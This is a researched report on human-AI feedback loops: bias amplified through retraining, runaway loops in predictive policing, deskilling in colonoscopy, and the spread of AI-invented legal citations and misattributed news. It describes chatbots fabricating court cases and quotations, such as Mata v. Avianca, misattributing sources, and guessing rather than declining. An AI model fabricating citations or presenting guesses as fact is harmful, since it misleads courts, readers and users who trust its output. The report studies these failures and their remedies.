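With h at 5 points and deference at 70%, the error rises to about 10.7 after five rounds instead of falling to 4.2. The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the employer trains only on decisions the system has influenced. If a fifth of the training data came from unbiased assessors who had not seen the recommendations, the error would fall to about 4.8 even with 90% deference in the rest. The model also keeps a and d constant, although recruiters who noticed the bias might defer less. It covers only errors in the same direction, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out in training.

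The size of *a* depends heavily on the data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people to look at sets of 12 faces for half a second and say whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sadder" for 53% of them. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sadder. The bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15, so *a* was about 5.

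They then trained the same network on two artificial sets of labels with the same small bias:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sadder" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sadder" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

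When the labels are random, the pictures don't help predict the answer, so the network does best by always choosing "sadder". A network trained on accurate labels can learn the real difference between sad and happy faces and gains little from the bias. Retraining may therefore exaggerate bias most where human judgments are inconsistent, as they often are in hiring. But a would probably not stay at 5 through repeated rounds, because people who copy an AI answer more consistently than people who judge for themselves, which should make later training data less noisy.

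### Patrols and crime records

A feedback loop can develop through data even if every record is accurate. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Officers then discover crimes where they patrol, and the software uses the records of those crimes to make its next recommendations. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes where this process leads.

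One model of predictive policing represents the forecast as an urn of coloured balls, with red for area A and black for area B. Each day a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the number of balls of each colour at the start determines how likely each level is. If the urn starts with one of each, every split between the areas is equally likely. The police never learn that the crime rates are equal, because they collect too little information about the area they neglect.

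The result is more extreme if the areas differ slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B's fair share of patrols would be about 52%, but in the long run it gets all of them. When the urn holds n_A balls for A and n_B for B, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B).

Police find more crime in area B both because its crime rate is slightly higher and because of the patrols it already receives. Each crime they find there leads to more patrols, which then find more crime.

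Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it. In this example, if the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, their formula puts B's share of patrols at about 53.6%, close to its fair share of 52.4%. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every area, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. The distortion is also larger where crime rates differ more and where the software relies mainly on discoveries.

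Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using data from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another, chosen at random, had seven. Yet estimates based on public health data put daily drug offences at 3.69 in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the first should have received about 61% of patrols. When the simulated police learned only from incidents they discovered themselves, the first area ended up with all the patrols. In simulations with the forecasting model from PredPol, a commercial system, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level.

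The researchers counter the feedback loop by discarding a larger share of the crimes police discover in heavily patrolled areas. If police go to area A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in area B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the estimated crime rates.

The runaway result also depends on police following the forecast. Suppose officers in the 10% and 11% example follow it on nine days in ten and toss a coin between the areas on the tenth. By the same reasoning, B then ends up with about 70% of the balls in the long run, rather than all of them. If they follow the forecast on seven days in ten, B's share is about 58%. Departing from the forecast helps here because it sends officers to the neglected area. But officers who ignored the forecast to visit neighbourhoods they already suspected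 would make the records more lopsided.

Ensign and colleagues show that such a loop can arise and under what conditions. They did not measure patrols in any city, so their work does not show how closely real officers follow forecasts or how far real crime records have drifted from actual crime rates.

### People who pick up the AI's bias

People can learn a system's bias from the answers they see, so the bias may persist after the system is removed. In the second half of their experiment, Glickman and Sharot recruited another 50 people, who chose "sadder" 49.9% of the time when they first judged the faces on their own. For each of 300 more sets, they then gave their own answer, saw the biased network's answer and decided whether to change theirs.

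People changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. The share of "sadder" among these first answers rose to 56.3%, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The share grew with exposure, from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

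A comparison group saw answers from other people instead of the AI and showed no reliable change (50.6% before and 51.5% during). This could be because human answers were less biased and less consistent, or because people pay more attention to an AI. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two further groups about where the answers came from:

| Answers came from | People believed they came from | "Sadder" in the last block |
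|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 54.6% |

Both explanations seem to be partly right. People learned the most bias when the answers came from the AI and they knew it.

This finding suggests that the hiring model is too optimistic. In that model, people who don't defer to the system correct its error, but after enough exposure, people may make the same error unprompted. Glickman and Sharot did not test a full feedback loop, however. They trained a network on one group's answers and showed its output to another group, but did not retrain it on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded.

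The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and saw estimates from an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased one, which was about 25 points too high, raised people's own estimates by only about 2 points on average, although the shift reached about 5 points among 50 people who spent five blocks with it. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

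The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing some of the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure barely changed (28.4% before and 27.3% after). Participants answered soon after seeing pictures that the researchers had described as AI-generated financial managers, so some may have guessed what the study was about. The researchers also do not know how long the effect lasts.

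*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens after people stop using a biased AI. Participants checked tissue images for signs of an invented disease. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. People could classify images of this type fairly easily without help.

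In one of the experiments, 199 people classified 60 images, about half of them with the AI's advice, and then 25 more without any advice. The table shows how often they misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong:

| | First 60 images | Next 25 images, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who had AI advice at first | 35% | 18% |
| People who never had AI advice | 6% | 5% |

After the AI was removed, people who had used it still made more than three times as many of these errors as people who never had. When images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no right answer, they also tended to choose the label that the AI had wrongly given to other images. The AI had never classified these evenly split images, so people had learned something more general than a list of its answers. Vicente and Matute suggest that the advice may have taught them a new rule for classifying the images.

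In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate hardly fell when the AI was withdrawn, from 37% to 33%. A little practice without the AI did not protect people. Those who did the task alone first made few errors (7%), but once they had the AI's advice they made as many as anyone else (37%). Noticing that the AI was fallible did not protect people either, since about 81% said they had detected mistakes in its advice.

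Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their participants did the unaided task straight after the assisted one. The participants were students and online volunteers who had only just learned the rule. A pathologist with years of training has much more experience to help them recognize an AI's mistakes, and usually learns eventually whether some of the diagnoses were right.

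A little evidence comes from medical practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used and adopted them. That need not be harmful if the criteria are good, but it would complicate any later test of the model against those clinicians' judgments, because the clinicians would agree with the model partly as a result of having used it.

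### Loss of skill

People may also become worse at a task because the AI does part of it for them. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of existing skills, from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never acquire them. Some of the papers it reviews treat overreliance as a cause of deskilling, and others as a consequence. If both are right, there is a feedback loop in which doctors who rely on the AI lose practice, become less able to catch its mistakes and have to rely on it more.

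The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did all 1,443 examinations. Their detection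 rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

After three months, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma, but Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of AI may have made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

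But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline was also steepest at the centre that had started with the highest detection rate (39.7%), which would be expected if that rate had been high partly by luck.

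The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors' attention may have slipped so far that the AI made up only part of the loss. A simpler explanation is that there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study can't show which explanation is right. In unaided examinations, the average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before AI was introduced to 0.063 after.

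The main follow-up found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
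|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Neither group did reliably better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different things.

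Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland might therefore be real but temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the AI, paid it too little attention to lose any skill. Some harm to the less experienced doctors could have been hidden, because three of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase and all of them had more practice by then.

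*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre, is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so unaided examinations continued alongside assisted ones, much as in Poland. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. However, doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

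For patients, the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm from doctors losing some of their unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. A doctor who has become somewhat less alert may still find more adenomas with AI than they once did alone. The lost skill would matter when the software was unavailable, or when it failed to mark an adenoma that the doctor would once have spotted, which would lead to an error of omission. None of these colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors who had lost skill also missed more of what the AI missed, so they don't establish the last step of the feedback loop.

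Trainees could be more vulnerable because they have less skill to fall back on, but the little evidence available is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helps trainees while they use it and names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

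Measuring a loss of skill requires turning the AI off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose doing this at intervals and calculating

(Q₂ − Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are a person's unaided scores at times t₁ and t₂. A negative result means that the person is getting worse. Di Santi and Florida have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. The Polish centres could make a similar comparison because a trial required them to switch the AI off on some days. A hospital that leaves it on all the time has no unaided results to compare, and could lose skill for years without seeing any change in its figures.

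## How does unchecked AI output spread false information?

False information from AI spreads when people accept an invented or distorted statement and put it into a document that others trust, such as a legal brief, a consultant's report or a news article. Courts keep the best records of this. By November 2026, one researcher had found 2,334 court decisions about false AI-generated material. That is few compared with the number of lawsuits, but it includes only errors that somebody caught. Review removes some false statements, and a second review can remove many more, but it helps much less if the second reviewer relies on the same AI or on the first reviewer's approval.

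### From a chatbot to the law databases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York, the claimant's lawyers needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing the case. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they asked ChatGPT. Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which was supposedly from a federal appeals court.

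When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and they cited other invented cases.

On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He named the invented cases in his ruling and attached a copy of the Varghese opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main providers of American case law, then added the full text of the fake opinion to their databases and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of it and added disclaimers.

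The text of Varghese reached the databases because it was part of a genuine ruling, and the publishers had no process yet for a ruling that contained fake law. Nobody at that step had to believe the case was real. An error can therefore keep spreading even after someone has exposed it. In this instance, later courts have not treated the fake case as real. By June 2026 other courts had cited the Mata ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and warned about invented cases.

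Judges don't always notice when someone cites court cases that an AI invented. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia court order that sided with someone who had apparently relied on such cases. An appeals court threw the order out, but it could do so only because the losing side appealed.

A British case shows how easily someone can pick up a fake citation. A report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) says that a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer produced during a web search. Browsing records suggest that people seldom open the sources under such answers.

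### What the court counts can show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total very high.

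Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, so it gained 879 over the next six months. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, and courts issued the second quarter's decisions at an even rate, only about 700 of those 879 decisions came after 17 May. The other 175 or so would be earlier decisions that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find more from recent quarters too.

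The errors are also becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A search can show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief describes it falsely. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

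Known cases are rare compared with all litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares more than 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher, because some bad citations get past both opposing lawyers and the court. The comparison also includes many lawsuits in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief that cited any cases.

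Tests of the models give a very different picture. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If its errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one:

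1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49.

Newer models may do better, and the errors probably cluster in some briefs, but the difference between one in two and one in 41,000 is still enormous. Lawsuits without AI-written briefs and people who check their citations before filing must account for much of it. Errors that nobody noticed account for the rest, but we can't tell from the counts how large that share is.

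UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which research tools made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

Counts of caught errors differ even for the same courts. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a looser rule and includes suspected and disputed incidents, some of which may not involve AI.

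The counts also can't show who is more careless. People representing themselves account for about 60% of Charlotin's American cases and 64% of Lee's British entries. Lee rightly warns against reading these shares as error rates, because nobody knows how many AI-written filings each group has submitted. Courts may also check citations more closely when they come from people without legal training.

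The counts do establish a minimum, and they show what kinds of mistakes get through. To estimate how common the mistakes are, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings. They would also need older filings for comparison, because people make citation errors without AI too. Liu and colleagues' AI checker found more than ten typing errors in the citations of briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had chatbots.

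Outside the courts, errors are even less likely to enter a public record. The invented references in Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government became known because the report was public. A company that finds an invented reference in a private consulting report can ask for a corrected copy. In research, a reader who can't find a cited paper may assume the author mistyped the title.

### Errors in news answers

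Researchers can sample AI answers about news directly rather than wait for complaints. One of the largest international tests of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

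The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), including claims that the cited source did not support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The 45% figure therefore covers more than false answers, and it is higher than the rate for a typical assistant.

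Sourcing errors can help false claims spread by attaching a trusted name to them. When Radio France's testers asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as Radio France's reporting. It linked to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France would have had reason to believe the answer and little chance of tracing its source.

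The journalists were not neutral judges, since their employers compete with AI assistants for readers, and they knew which answers came from AI. They also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which gave the assistants more chances to misattribute claims. But the questions came from real audiences, and, as one would expect, harder questions produced more problems. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of answers about the death toll of a recent earthquake in Myanmar.

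The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test, published in February 2025. In the BBC's share of the results, answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said when it published the larger study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

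The results of two tests from May 2026 seem to conflict on whether chatbots have become reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models 150 questions a day about fresh news for 14 days. The models answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the top four each exceeded 90%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

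The topics and models differed, but so did the unit of counting. A longer answer makes many claims, and one false claim is enough to count against it. If 4% of claims are false and an answer contains ten, about a third of answers will contain an error:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34.

A chatbot could therefore be right 96% of the time by one measure and wrong a third of the time by the other.

Some publishers appear to print material that AI invented. A June 2026 article on Techdirt, a technology news site, lists five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Someone who checks a chatbot's claim by searching the web could find an article containing such material and take it for confirmation.

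### How often models guess

False claims reach users partly because models often guess when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

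The rates differ greatly between leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

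The 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly and has a guessing rate g, the share of all questions it answers wrongly is

(1 − a) × g.

A model with a lower guessing rate can still misinform people more often if it answers fewer questions correctly. Suppose one model has a guessing rate of 59% and answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on about 12 of the other 20 and declines the rest. A second model with a guessing rate of 50% that answers only 60 correctly gives 20 wrong answers.

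A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong guess may look just like a right answer. In the broadcasters' test, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### What survives review

An invented example shows how many errors get through a fairly careful organisation. A team uses AI to write material containing 1,000 factual claims, of which 40 are false. Reviewers check 59% of the claims and catch 70% of the false ones they check. If they choose which claims to check at random, the expected number of false claims left is

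40 × (1 − 0.59 × 0.70) ≈ 23.5.

About 23 false claims therefore remain. Reviewers never check about 16 of them, and check the other seven without noticing anything wrong. In this example, checking every claim with the same skill would leave 12 errors, while perfect skill on the same 59% of claims would leave about 16. Real reviewers don't choose claims at random, so they will do better if false claims look suspicious and worse if false claims look safe, as with an invented case that has a realistic name and citation.

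A second reviewer who worked independently, with the same coverage and skill, would reduce the 23.5 to about 14. But second reviewers often know that someone has approved the material, and some use the AI that wrote it. The table shows what could happen, again with invented rates:

| Second check | Claims checked | False ones caught, of those checked | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5 |
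| Independent and as good as the first | 59% | 70% | 13.8 |
| Less thorough because the first reviewer approved | 20% | 70% | 20.2 |
| Relies on the model that made the errors | 59% | 20% | 20.7 |

Even the independent reviewer would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the first reviewer has already removed the easier errors. The claims that remain also look more trustworthy because one or two reviewers have approved them. Later readers then have less reason to check these claims, and some may end up in the data that trains later systems.

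### Checking AI with AI

The lawyers in *Mata* made the mistake in the last row of the table when they used ChatGPT to confirm its own citations. About a third of the users in F-Secure's survey had used AI to fact-check AI. Whether this works depends largely on whether the check can use evidence the first answer lacked.

Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs to test whether GPT-5 could catch them. With access to legal databases and the web, it caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without that access. It caught every invented case and 84% of the misrepresentations of real ones, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A checker without the relevant source has the same difficulty as the lawyers with their limited subscription. These figures don't include how often GPT-5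 flagged correct citations.

Asking the same model again can help if the first answer left out something the model could have supplied. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models workplace statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgment in terms of causal relationships, and 71% to 100% of the new answers included the warning.

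This is a limited test of checking. The follow-up question named the kind of mistake to look for, which an ordinary user would not know. Every scenario also called for caution, so a model that added a warning to everything would have scored perfectly. Reconsidering an answer also can't give a model a fact it never had.

AI checkers can also defer to another tool's approval. Software companies increasingly combine language models with static analysers, which examine code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models detect when an analyser's notes are wrong. They took pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and asked models whether each was vulnerable. Some notes falsely stated that the necessary safety check was present in a flawed function or missing from a fixed one. The full study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations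 and 16,572 audits.

The false assurances did more harm than the false alarms. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same code. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of them. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the line in question and found the check.

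Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. A note that something is missing prompts a search for it, which a note that it is present does not. People who read "approved" on a document have similarly little reason to check it, though the experiment involved only models.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Rewording the assurances as claims that still needed verifying worked less reliably, raising detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions but producing a gain on new ones small enough to be due to chance.

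A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then judged the function with a list of the notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws deepseek-chat caught when the analyser had wrongly declared the code safe from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

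## What makes people check AI output more carefully?

People check AI output more carefully when checking is easy and when they gain something by being right. Source links and payment for accuracy have made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Many other remedies, including designs that make people think before seeing the advice, mostly make them accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong.

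Whether that helps depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose it is wrong in a share e of cases, and a remedy raises the share of correct decisions by G points when the AI is wrong but lowers it by B points when the AI is right. Overall accuracy then changes by

eG − (1 − e)B.

The more accurate the AI, the more the lost good advice matters.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept AI output. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to catch hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions in an experiment and analyzed data from 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested an answer with a short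 explanation, but its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

In one forcing design, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw it only if they clicked a button, and in a third they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or worked without AI.

The three forcing designs gave similar results. When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle row is an estimate from the other two:

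| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals the AI got right, which left overall accuracy almost unchanged. With effects of this size, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

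The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be chance, and people might respond differently to a better AI. But the calculation suggests that forcing makes most sense where accepting a wrong suggestion does far more harm than missing a right one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could have been due to chance. The dislike was clearer among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Forcing cut this group's overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Both halves found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoyed demanding thought also got the whole answer right more often, including the replacement. Forcing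 may therefore be most helpful to people who already enjoy thinking hard.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias. It also mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

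Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

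People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors and people who imagined changes missed reliably more than they did, the most of any group, although users considered imagining changes more helpful. But no forcing design differed reliably from clicking "Proceed" in overreliance or underreliance. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the designs also rank in exactly the opposite order and the harder tasks become the easier ones, perhaps because right answers were coded as wrong. So this is weak evidence that forcing people to answer a question helps, though it suggests that the choice of question matters.

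A gentler kind of cognitive forcing shows people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced overreliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for shortest paths and the other in which 210 people corrected short texts. But *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete solutions did.

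### Why explanations often fail

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes by exposing its bad reasoning. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as people were. Some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had counted most. Each group had about 100 people.

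On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. This happened even though people learned after each review whether they had been right. They could also earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI, because it was right only 84% of the time.

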